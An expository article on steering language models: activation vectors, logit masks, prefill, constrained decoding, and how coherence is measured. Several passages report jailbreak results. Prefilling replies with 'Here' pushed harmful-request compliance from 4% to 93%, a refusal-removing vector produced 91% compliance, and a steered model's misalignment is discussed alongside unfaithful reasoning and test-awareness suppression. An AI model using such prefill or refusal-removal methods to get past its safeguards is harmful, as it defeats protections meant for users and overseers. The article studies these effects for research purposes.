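# What happens when a language model is steered away from its natural continuation

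## What it means to steer a model off its own continuation

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer requests. A model's natural continuation is the text it produces from a given context when no one interferes. Steering, in the broad sense, means interfering while the model writes, whether by changing the numbers inside the network, making particular words more or less likely, or writing part of the reply and letting the model carry on from there.

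Researchers steer models to control their tone or topic, and to test what an internal state does. If changing the state changes the behaviour, the state probably helps produce it. Steering often has side effects. The text can turn repetitive or false, and the reasoning a model writes before its answer may stop matching the process that produced the answer. It is also hard to tell what steering has changed inside the model. A model that no longer mentions a belief may have temporarily lost it, or may still be acting on it.

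### How a model picks its next word

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and writes out the computation that selects one. The model first turns each token in the context into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the result. Both steps add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers read.

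After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix. This gives the logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Users can change the probabilities with the temperature setting, which *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes as a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, while one near zero makes the top token almost certain to be drawn.

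Each chosen token joins the context, and the whole computation runs again, so the effects of even a small intervention are hard to contain. Suppose an intervention has an independent one-in-fifty chance of changing the sampled token at each step. About 87% of 100-token replies will then contain at least one changed token, and from the first change onward the model is continuing a text it would not have written. Some of what looks like the effect of a steering method is therefore the model's ordinary response to an odd context. Random sampling also gives any context many natural continuations, so a fair comparison needs many steered and many unsteered replies.

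### Where to intervene

Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model generates:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The vector is usually a difference of means. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built vectors this way for personas such as "evil" and "humorous". They took five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that induce the trait and five that discourage it, put 20 questions to the model under each, averaged the activations over the replies, and subtracted one average from the other. With this vector, α = 1 shifts h at every position by the average gap between the two sets of replies, and a negative α shifts it the other way. The gap includes everything on which the two sets differ, so if the evil replies also happened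 to be shorter, the vector would partly encode brevity.

Another source for v is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) writes the reconstruction as

ĥ = b + Σ_f z_f d_f

where b is a constant, d_f is the direction of dictionary entry f, and z_f is how strongly that entry is active. For any given token nearly all the z_f are zero. The entries are the SAE latents, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a style. To steer with one, the experimenter sets v = d_f. This is narrower than a difference of means, but the latent's name is somebody's interpretation of when it fires, and the interpretation can be wrong.

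Steering can also remove a direction from h. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) does this at every layer and token position by subtracting the component of h along the unwanted directions. For one direction q of length 1, the result is h' = h − (h·q)q.

Interventions on the logits come later in the computation. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, subtracting 3 from the first token's logit multiplies its weight by e⁻³, about 0.05, because the softmax exponentiates the logits. Its weight falls from 0.7 to 0.035, and the three weights now add up to 0.335. Dividing each by this total gives new probabilities of about 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. A mask goes further and sets the logit to minus infinity, which reduces the token's probability to zero.

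| Token | Natural probability | After a logit penalty of 3 | After a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

In every column, the second token is twice as likely as the third. The penalty redistributes the probability taken from the first token to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had, whether or not they can serve the same function.

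Constrained decoding applies a mask at every step to keep the output within a rule or format. Because the mask looks only one token ahead, this is not the same as sampling from all the texts that obey the rule. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used masks to keep words like "wait" and "hmm" out of a model's reasoning. When a word spans several tokens, their program blocks only the last one. For example, "Alternatively" consists of three tokens and the mask forbids the third, so the model has already written two pieces of the word and has to finish it some other way. Any awkwardness that follows comes from how the ban works and isn't evidence of whether the model needed the word.

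Prefill steers a model by changing its text. Someone else writes the opening of the model's turn, and the model continues it. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) forced replies to harmful requests to begin with the word "Here". On one Llama model, this raised the measured success rate of such requests from 4% to 93%. The network processes the inserted words as it would any others, even though the model did not write them.

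### How steering differs from prompting and retraining

Like prompting, prefilling works through text, but it puts that text in the model's own turn, as though the model had already started to comply. The model can treat a prompt as a request and refuse it, because a prompt sits in the user's or the system's turn.

The difference between prompting and activation steering is subtler, because a prompt changes activations too. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured these changes by taking replies that a model had written under a steering prompt, running them through the model with and without that prompt, and subtracting the activations. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Adding αv with a fixed α changes activations by the same amount at every token, including those where a prompt would have changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues prove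 that, under assumptions that ordinary models meet, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces an internal state produced by activation steering.

Retraining changes the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, and so affects every later conversation, while prompts, prefills, logit penalties and steering vectors leave the weights unchanged. Retraining and steering vectors can still use the same data. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) collected 400 sentences about each of 60 concepts, such as "carrot", and used them both to fine-tune a model (a short round of retraining) and to compute steering vectors. For prompting, they told the model that it was a chatbot specialising in the concept.

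### How researchers measure damage

The usual measure that takes little compute is perplexity, which expresses how unlikely a text is under a given model. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token, then exponentiating the result. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 give a perplexity of 4, the same as a uniform random choice among four tokens at each step. The scoring model can be the original one with steering switched off, as in the work of Izawa and colleagues, or a separate model, as in the work of Macocco and colleagues.

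Low perplexity doesn't guarantee fluent text, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. One steered model in the study by Macocco and colleagues wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with a judge's fluency ratings, while the share of distinct words in the text had a correlation of 0.81. Fine-tuned models also scored worse on perplexity when their prose was ornate but still fluent.

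Perplexity can also miss a plain mistake in otherwise orderly text. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a common type of transformer copies prefixes of any length from some endless string correctly and with near certainty, then it copies some other strings wrongly at a perplexity close to the best possible value. Perplexity averages over the whole string, so getting a single 1 wrong at the end of a long row of zeros barely changes it. A wrong date in a fluent paragraph is a similar error.

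A coherence score, meant to capture what perplexity misses, comes from a judge model, a second language model that rates text against written criteria. Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini give text a single score from 0 to 100 for clarity, absence of invented facts and lack of confusion. Because the score combines all three, a fall from 90 to 60 could mean that the text became garbled or that it became false. Ratings of how well a text reads are also no guide to whether it is true. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) rated answers to legal questions for relevance and found a correlation with correctness of only 0.08 across individual answers.

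Task accuracy is a more objective measure, since it counts how many questions with known answers the steered model gets right. Steering studies often use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. But the model only has to answer each question with a letter, so the exam can miss a loss of coherence in longer text. For five of the six personas that Izawa and colleagues tested, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the model's free text was already incoherent.

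Most of the evidence about steered text therefore relies on judge models, which make errors. Macocco and colleagues checked their judge by rating 1,200 texts themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge's agreement with the humans was 0.62 on fluency and only 0.46 on whether the text followed its instruction. The humans agreed with one another at 0.82 on a smaller shared set of texts.

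Judges are particularly weak at catching factual errors. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave judges answers with and without the source material the answers should have followed. On one benchmark, where chance is 0.5, the three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. A judge that sees only a steered reply also has no source to check, so it will tend to pass fluent falsehoods. Adding more judges helps less than expected because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were individually more accurate, but together they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

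### Faithful reasoning

Many models write a reasoning trace, a passage of step-by-step text, before they answer. A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, a definition that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) takes from Jacovi and Goldberg. In the common test, experimenters plant a hint in the question, for instance that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A and the trace never mentions the professor, they count the trace as unfaithful. In other tests, they interfere with the reasoning itself. They replace the trace with three dots and check whether the answer changes, or train the model to forget one step and check whether it still gives the same answer.

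Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since a trace summarizes a very large computation and has to leave things out. Their data support this only for some hints. When the hint came from the professor, sampling up to 16 traces usually produced at least one that mentioned it, in one of the three models. When the hint was in the question's metadata, more sampling hardly helped. Steering makes the distinction harder to apply because the answer is changed by a vector, which doesn't correspond to any words in the context. A trace that omits the vector is incomplete, but it is also unfaithful if it gives reasons that didn't affect the answer.

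### Suppression and removal

Suppose a steering vector stops a model from writing that it is being tested. This is suppression if the model's internal representation of being tested, or the effect of that representation on its behaviour, remains. It is removal if the statement, the representation and the effect all disappear while the intervention is on. A logit mask is clearly suppression, because it acts after the network has finished computing the step and leaves in place whatever favoured the banned token. The models that Yu and colleagues barred from writing "wait" could still use other words to go back and check their work. With activation steering, one has to test whether the representation and its effect remain.

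One test uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They run it while the intervention is on and see whether the property is still legible. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) did this with prompts that forbid a concept, and the concept was easier to recover from the model's hidden states than in matched cases where it was absent. (A prompt that forbids a concept usually has to name it, so some trace is unsurprising.)

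This test can mislead when applied to activation steering, because steering changes a linear probe's reading directly. For a probe with direction w, adding αv to the activation h changes the reading from w·h to w·h + α(w·v), a known shift that doesn't depend on the rest of the network. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) uses that shift as its unit of steering dose. Probes at later layers are also affected, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. A probe whose direction has little overlap with v is more informative, but it still shows only that the property can be read from the activations. In the same study, steering along the directions that the probes read best had no effect on the behaviour under study. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* points out that evidence that the output depends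 on a property comes from deleting the property during the computation, not just from reading it.

A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a feature is gone. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines a small artificial network that had learned to keep a feature out of its output. The feature remained behind an activation threshold, and restoring a single number from an earlier version of the network partly exposed it. In a variant where training had weakened the feature further, stronger probes still found traces of it. Large language models may behave differently from such a small network.

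The other test measures behaviour that the intervention did not target. If a model has stopped representing that it is under test, any behaviour that depended on that belief should also change, including how it handles a risky request. If it stops mentioning tests but otherwise behaves exactly as a model under test does, the belief probably still influences it. Steering also does general damage, which alters untargeted behaviour for reasons unrelated to the belief. Careful experimenters therefore repeat the run with a norm-matched random direction, a vector as long as v but without its meaning, and compare the results.

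The tests can give conflicting results. A probe may still detect the property even though no behaviour seems to depend on it anymore. This counts as suppression by definition, although the model may no longer use the remaining representation. If the probe finds nothing but the untargeted behaviour is unchanged, the probe was most likely applied in the wrong place.

Even a clean removal lasts only as long as the intervention, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. Switching it off restores the original network, but the words the model wrote under steering stay in the context. Most software also stores the activations of earlier tokens to save computing time. The model can therefore keep working from steered material after the steering has stopped.

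## Mathematical results on leaving the model's distribution

For a given prompt, a language model assigns every possible reply a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Steering replaces this distribution with another. Some consequences of this follow from arithmetic alone and hold for any model.

The usual measure of how far a new distribution q has moved from the original p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

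KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

The sum runs over all replies y. It is the average, over replies drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply is under q than under p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every reply that q produces is ten times as likely under q as under p, the divergence is ln 10, about 2.3 nats.

### The least a constraint can cost

Suppose every reply has to meet some condition, such as being valid JSON (a common data format), and that the natural model meets it with probability P(valid). Many distributions produce only valid replies. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, show that the one closest to the original is the original conditioned on validity:

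g(y) = p(y) / P(valid) for valid replies, and 0 for all others

Conditioning multiplies the probability of every valid reply by the same factor, 1/P(valid), so its divergence from p is −ln P(valid). Any other distribution q that produces only valid replies satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖g) − ln P(valid)

A KL divergence is never negative, so −ln P(valid) is the minimum, and only g reaches it.

Drawing replies from the natural model until one is valid gives a sample from g, and takes 1/P(valid) attempts on average. If the model meets a condition one time in ten, g diverges from the model by 2.3 nats and a sample takes ten attempts. If the model meets it one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats and a sample takes a million attempts, so people look for faster methods.

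Conditioning also preserves the odds between any two valid replies. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model assigns 100 times as much probability to a sentence saying potatoes were first cultivated in South America as to the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences are valid, the ratio is still 100 after conditioning. Conditioning can also multiply the share of incoherent replies by at most 1/P(valid). If 0.1% of natural replies are incoherent and a tenth of natural replies are valid, at most 1% of the conditioned replies are incoherent, and the share reaches 1% only if all the incoherent replies are valid. When P(valid) is one in a million, the bound is useless, because every valid reply could come from the incoherent 0.1%.

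The minimum applies to any method that guarantees the condition, whatever it does inside the network. Activation steering rarely guarantees the condition, but a similar minimum holds for partial success. Raising the frequency of a behaviour from a to b requires a KL divergence of at least b ln(b/a) + (1−b) ln((1−b)/(1−a)) from the original distribution. Going from 4% of replies to 99% therefore requires at least 3.1 nats. A steering vector may move the distribution much further than that, since adding αv does not hold the rest of the text fixed.

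Prefill makes conditioning computationally easy. Kim and colleagues note that if the condition is a fixed opening, sampling the rest of the reply in the ordinary way gives exactly g. Suppose a model begins one reply in a thousand with "Here". Prefilling that word produces a distribution with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the model's own, and the rest of the reply is a fair sample of what the model writes when it begins that way unprompted. Inserting words halfway through a reply doesn't give g, because the model has already written the first half and true conditioning would have changed that half as well.

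### Masking token by token

Constrained decoding, the common shortcut, masks one token at a time and usually doesn't produce g. Park and colleagues (2024) analysed the discrepancy in their work on grammar-aligned decoding. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example adapted from that work. A model writes five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. The rule is that a string starting with 0 must contain only zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, so conditioning gives each a probability of 1/17. Masking gives the string of zeros a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is still 0 half the time and every digit after an initial 0 is forced.

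The distortion can also reverse the model's preference. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Each token has one valid ending, which has probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Without steering, the model writes the valid A reply 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of the time and the valid B reply 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time, so P(valid) is 0.099.

| | Valid A reply | Valid B reply | Invalid replies | Divergence from natural model |
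|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural model | 0.9% | 9% | 90.1% | 0 |
| Conditioning | 9% | 91% | 0 | 2.31 nats |
| Masking | 90% | 10% | 0 | 4.16 nats |

The mask has no effect on the first token, because both A and B can still lead to a valid reply. Once the model has written A, the mask leaves only 1% of what it would have written next. Masking therefore multiplies the probability of the A reply by 100, while conditioning multiplies it by about 10. The upper limit on incoherent replies also rises by a factor of 100 under masking. If 0.1% of natural replies were incoherent, masking could in principle raise the share to 10%.

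Correcting the first step requires multiplying each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would then finish validly without the constraint. In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B, the 1-to-10 ratio that conditioning requires. Park and colleagues called this chance expected future grammaticality. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call it future validity and prove that a masking step is exact if and only if future validity is the same for every allowed token. A ban on one rare word nearly meets this condition, but a grammar with nested brackets doesn't, because opening one bracket too many can make a valid ending very unlikely.

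Future validity is hard to compute. Nie and colleagues prove that for general grammars the exact calculation is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Kim and colleagues show that, if P ≠ NP, there are models and conditions for which no efficient token-by-token generator reproduces g. Their proof uses replies that consist of a hard puzzle followed by a correct solution. To write the puzzle with the right probabilities, a generator would have to compute in advance whether it can be solved.

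Some algorithms approximate g. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes one by Park and colleagues, which samples repeatedly and lowers its estimate of future validity wherever it finds a dead end. It ran up to 20 times slower than masking. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor on 1,000 unconstrained replies per grammar, using information that the masking software already tracks. Their method's divergence from g was on average a fifth to a quarter of masking's, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking.

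How much the gap between masking and conditioning matters depends on the constraint. Nie and colleagues measured it by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For small sets of JSON strings, with the model Qwen3-8B, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets 16 characters long, it reached 0.996. The bracket result is less alarming than it looks, because without a mask the model wrote a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. Even perfect conditioning would therefore produce a distribution with a KL divergence of 16 nats from the model's own, and the model's preferences among strings it so rarely writes probably matter little.

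Of the distributions that satisfy a constraint, conditioning gives the one closest to the model, which may not be the one closest to good text. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* with a constraint on tokenization. The software that prepares training text always splits a given string into tokens the same way, but models give a little probability to other splits, which the constraint bans. Both masking and conditioning improved predictions of unseen text. Conditioning did better for all six models on one corpus, but masking did better for five of the six on the other, which was drawn from Wikipedia. The differences were small, in most cases about one bit per document or less, but the Wikipedia results show that distortion relative to the model can be harmless or even useful.

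### Whether masking can make a correct answer less likely

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, published a theorem that seems to clear masking of the charge of lowering accuracy. Let Z_t be the share of probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at step t, following the path of a particular answer Y of T tokens. If the constraint allows Y, then

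P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Each Z_t is at most 1, so the division cannot make Y less likely. It makes Y more likely whenever the mask removes a token with positive probability anywhere along the path. If Y is the correct answer, accuracy can only stay the same or rise. (The formula itself is older: Vieira and colleagues derived it in 2025 for their tokenization constraint.)

The A and B replies fit the theorem. For A, the product of the Z terms is 1 × 0.01, so its probability after masking is 0.009/0.01 = 0.9. For B, the product is 1 × 0.9, so its probability is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. Masking raises the probability of both valid replies, A's by a factor of 100 and B's by a ninth. If B is correct, accuracy rises from 9% to 10%, while the probability of the wrong answer, A, rises from 0.9% to 90%.

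The theorem is true but weaker than it sounds, because its baseline is a natural model whose invalid replies score zero, and in the example nine tenths of the replies are invalid. Discarding invalid replies and trying again until one is valid would give B 91% of the time. A majority vote over several valid replies would also usually pick B without the mask and A with it.

The theorem also rests on assumptions that often fail in practice. One is that the constraint allows the correct answer. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) studies an incomplete type checker for the programming language TypeScript. The checker rejects some correct programs, such as those that refer to a function defined further down. A task usually has many correct programs. The allowed ones gain probability and the forbidden ones lose all of theirs, so the total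 probability of a correct program can fall, as it did in most of the paper's comparisons. In one case the checker blocked a valid reference that the model favoured, and the text degenerated from there. Constrained runs also hit their time or token limits far more often than unconstrained ones. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of failure because it applies only to finished answers of a fixed length.

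Nguyen and colleagues also assume that an answer should count as wrong if it is right in substance but not in the required format. That is reasonable when a program has to read the output, but it gives masking an advantage that would disappear if a person graded the answers.

The assumption that matters most for steering is that the prompt and the reasoning trace are the same with and without the mask. An earlier paper by much the same team, *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), writes the probability of an answer A to a question q as a sum over reasoning traces R:

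P(A | q) = Σ_R P(A | R, q) P(R | q)

The theorem covers only the first factor. A mask that operates while the model is still reasoning also changes the second. Suppose 80% of a model's traces use notation that the format forbids. Those traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time, so natural accuracy is 82%. If a mask bans the notation and leaves only the other traces, accuracy falls to 50%, even though the mask still allows every correct answer. In the October paper, the team accepts that the effect is indeterminate when a constraint removes some good and some bad traces.

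The remedy in *Thinking Before Constraining* is to let the model reason freely and switch the mask on when it produces a token that marks the end of the reasoning. This leaves P(R | q) unchanged, as the theorem requires. However, the paper's formula for the case without the remedy understates the distortion from masking, because it rescales all the surviving traces by a single constant, which describes conditioning. The program masks token by token, so it inflates some traces more than others, as it did with the A reply.

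### Internal states that no prompt produces

Masks and prefills act on tokens, so their effect on the distribution has an explicit formula. Activation steering acts inside the network and has no such formula. Mishra and colleagues ask whether any prompt could have produced the internal states that steering creates. They treat the network as a function from prompts to activations. This function can't be surjective, meaning it can't reach every point of its target space, because only finitely many prompts fit into a context window, while activations lie in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The states that prompts can produce are isolated points in that space, and the question is whether steering can land on one.

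The natural states, those that prompts produce without steering, form a finite or countable set. Such a set has no volume, so a random steering vector has probability zero of moving a state onto one of them. A difference-of-means vector is harder to analyze because it comes from the same weights as the states, and some regularity in those weights might make a steered state equal a natural one. The proof therefore treats the weights Θ as random, since training starts from random values. For two different prompts, let d(Θ) be the squared distance between the steered state on one and the natural state on the other. If the network uses smooth activation functions, d is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. So it is enough to find one setting of the weights for which d isn't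 zero, and the team constructs one by hand. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends the argument to networks after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The proof also requires that the contrast sets used to compute the vector vary in length and wording, as real ones do.

The last theorem concerns an adversary who picks the steering vector so that a steered state exactly matches a natural one. This is possible at one position, but the two sequences of states almost surely separate again at the next token.

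The team ran two main checks on three small models, using one vector that turns off refusal and another that induces an "evil" persona. The first check used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position until one matches. It recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. This failure was almost inevitable, because steering shifts the state at the first position by a fixed vector, and a match would require another token's state to differ from the original's by exactly that vector. Choosing the nearest token at each position was more informative. It usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, which shows that the steered states were usually still closer to the prompt they came from than to the alternatives.

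In the second check, the team tested whether longer prompts could imitate the refusal vector. They put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request, then measured the distance between the resulting activations and the steered ones. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, yet its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This suggests that the two methods produce similar behaviour in different ways. But a long prefix changes activations for many reasons unrelated to refusal, so total distance is an imprecise measure. Measuring only movement along the refusal direction would have been a better test.

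The theorems don't show that steering moves a model far from the activations that prompts can produce, or that it makes the text incoherent. A steered activation may match none of those activations and still be very close to one. Similarly, rational numbers are countable, so a random point on a line almost surely isn't rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so some gap must exist between the steered activation and the nearest one they can produce, but the theorems give no lower bound on its size. They apply equally to a steering strength of one billionth, which would leave the next-token probabilities practically unchanged, because those probabilities vary continuously with the activations. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near misses to future work. Their proofs also assume unlimited numerical precision,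 though the empirical results held in a model that stores its weights in 4-bit form.

The theorems concern internal states, not text. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so with ordinary sampling the unsteered model could also write anything the steered model writes, if only very rarely. The paper's claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" is therefore true only if behaviour means the exact internal state. A natural state also doesn't guarantee coherence, since even a prompt of random characters produces a natural state.

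The theorems do weaken the inference that if steering can make a model misbehave, some prompt can too. One Llama model, trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, complied with 91% of harmful requests under steering but with none when researchers prefilled its reply with "Here". Prefilling with "Here" is only one text-based attack, and a cleverer one might succeed.

### Whether small errors add up

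Most interventions stay on for the whole reply, so their effects can accumulate. A well-known argument holds that even without steering, small error rates make a language model's long replies unreliable. If each token is correct with probability 0.999, a reply of 1,000 tokens is entirely correct with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. An intervention that doubled the error rate to 0.2% would reduce this to about 0.14. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the argument, which it traces to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues.

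The calculation is weak because it assumes that errors are independent and that no later token repairs them. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) states that the calculation is exact if the error rate after a correct beginning is the same at every step and any error makes the final output wrong. These conditions fit a long sum done without checking, but they fit an essay poorly because an odd word in the second paragraph needn't spoil the tenth, and most tokens have no single correct choice.

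Dependence between errors can change the result in either direction. An error rate of 0.1% means one error per 1,000-token reply on average. If errors come in clusters of ten, nine replies in ten have none. But an early mistake can also cause later ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which errors already in the context caused more errors in both small and large models, unless the model reasoned in writing first. This makes the 63% of replies that contain an error worse, but it doesn't change the 37% that have none, because that figure depends only on when the first error comes.

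*Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that the error rate is not uniform, because a small share of tokens accounts for most of the dependence on earlier text. But an uneven error rate alone doesn't stop the chance of an error-free reply from falling with length. If only one token in ten could be wrong, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance of a perfect 1,000-token reply would be 0.99^100, again about 0.37. The objection holds only if errors at the other tokens are harmless or if the model can correct them.

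A model is much more likely to get through a long task if it can correct its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models such a task with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and permanently failed. Suppose that at each step, a clean run has a 0.001 probability of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 0.09 probability of recovering and a 0.01 probability of failing. About 91% of runs then survive 1,000 steps. If steering prevented recovery without making errors or failure more likely, survival would fall to about 41%.

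The KL divergence for a whole reply equals the sum of the average divergences at each token. Unlike calculating the chance of an error, this requires no assumption of independence. An intervention that shifts the next-token probabilities by 0.01 nats per token therefore moves a 1,000-token reply 10 nats from the natural continuation. A reply that far away need not be worse. A model steered to answer in French instead of English may diverge just as much and still be coherent.

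## Experiments that vary steering strength and measure coherence

The theorems on activation steering set no minimum on how far steering moves a model, so only experiments can show how much damage a given strength does. Experimenters usually fix a steering vector and raise its strength α in steps. A judge model then rates the replies separately for the desired trait and for coherence. In most such experiments, weak steering changes little, stronger steering produces the trait in readable text, and even stronger steering makes the text incoherent.

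In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot with one SAE latent held at a high value. It brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in replies on almost any subject. Later that year, Anthropic evaluated steering with such latents and found a middle range of strengths that shifted the model's answers while reducing its abilities only a little. Its abilities declined more outside that range.

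### Where the text breaks down

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, formatting habits and impressions of famous scientists. They added each vector at layer 15 with strength α between 1 and 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. As α increased, trait scores rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell, presumably because the text became too garbled to express the trait. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths.

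Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence over all trials, while replies from models that Bas and Novak simply told to adopt the behaviour averaged about 88. The gap probably overstates how much careful steering reduces coherence, because the average for steered replies includes strengths that nobody would choose. Still, the prompted replies show that a model can play a pirate or a narcissist and remain coherent, so the behaviour itself doesn't explain the lower scores.

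Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on trait expression and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can change the manner of a reply but can't supply the biographical facts an impression needs. For a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples still worked at strengths where vectors from fewer examples had failed. This makes sense because an average over few examples contains more noise, and α multiplies the noise along with the signal.

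Coherence can break down suddenly as steering strength increases. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) briefly retrained Qwen3.5-27B on insecure computer code, then averaged the differences between the retrained and original models' activations on the same prompts. Adding this vector to the original model's activations made it more willing to answer harmful requests. They tested five strengths (α) on 313 such requests and counted a reply as coherent if the judge scored it above 50 out of 100. At α = 1, all 313 replies were coherent and one was harmful. At α = 2.5, 37% of replies were both coherent and harmful. Only 20% of replies were coherent at α = 3, and only four (1.3%) were at α = 5.

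The share of replies that were both coherent and harmful fell to 13% at α = 3 and to zero at α = 5. But 40 of the 63 replies that were still coherent at α = 3 were harmful, so the drop in that share doesn't show that stronger steering made the model safe again.

A value of α means little outside its own experiment. In this sweep, Cao and colleagues added a vector at each of the first 16 layers, and the additions accumulated because the residual stream carries each one forward. In another experiment, they steered only layers 22 to 25, using a vector from a model retrained on secure code, and all 313 replies stayed coherent at α = 3. The two experiments used different directions and layers, and probably vectors of different lengths, which the team did not rescale, so the comparison can't show which difference kept the replies coherent.

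Part of the suddenness follows from the softmax. Suppose the vector acts at the very end of the network, where each unit of α adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. Take a token with a natural probability of 0.1%, and let each unit of α raise its logit by 2 relative to all the others. Its probability then changes as follows:

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at each step | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |

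At α = 1, the token appears at least once in about half of all 100-token replies, so a reader might hardly notice the steering. At α = 5, the model writes almost nothing else. These figures are only a rough guide, because the effect of real steering passes through many layers before it reaches the logits, but they show that equal steps in α can have very unequal effects.

### Repetition and truncation

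*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) divides the failures into repetition collapse, where the model writes the same thing over and over, and truncation collapse, where the reply stops too soon. The experiments steered Llama 3.1 8B with difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours relevant to safety. Collapse began abruptly, and how easily it happened depended on the behaviour and on whether the vector pushed the model towards or away from that behaviour.

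Given the arithmetic above, a single mechanism could produce both types. If the vector favours an ordinary token, the model keeps writing it, and each copy in the context makes the next one more likely. If the vector favours the marker that ends a reply, the reply ends. The sweep by Cao and colleagues produced both types from the same request. At α = 3, the reply opened with the same formatting tag four times in a row, and at α = 5 it opened with a line break and end-of-text markers.

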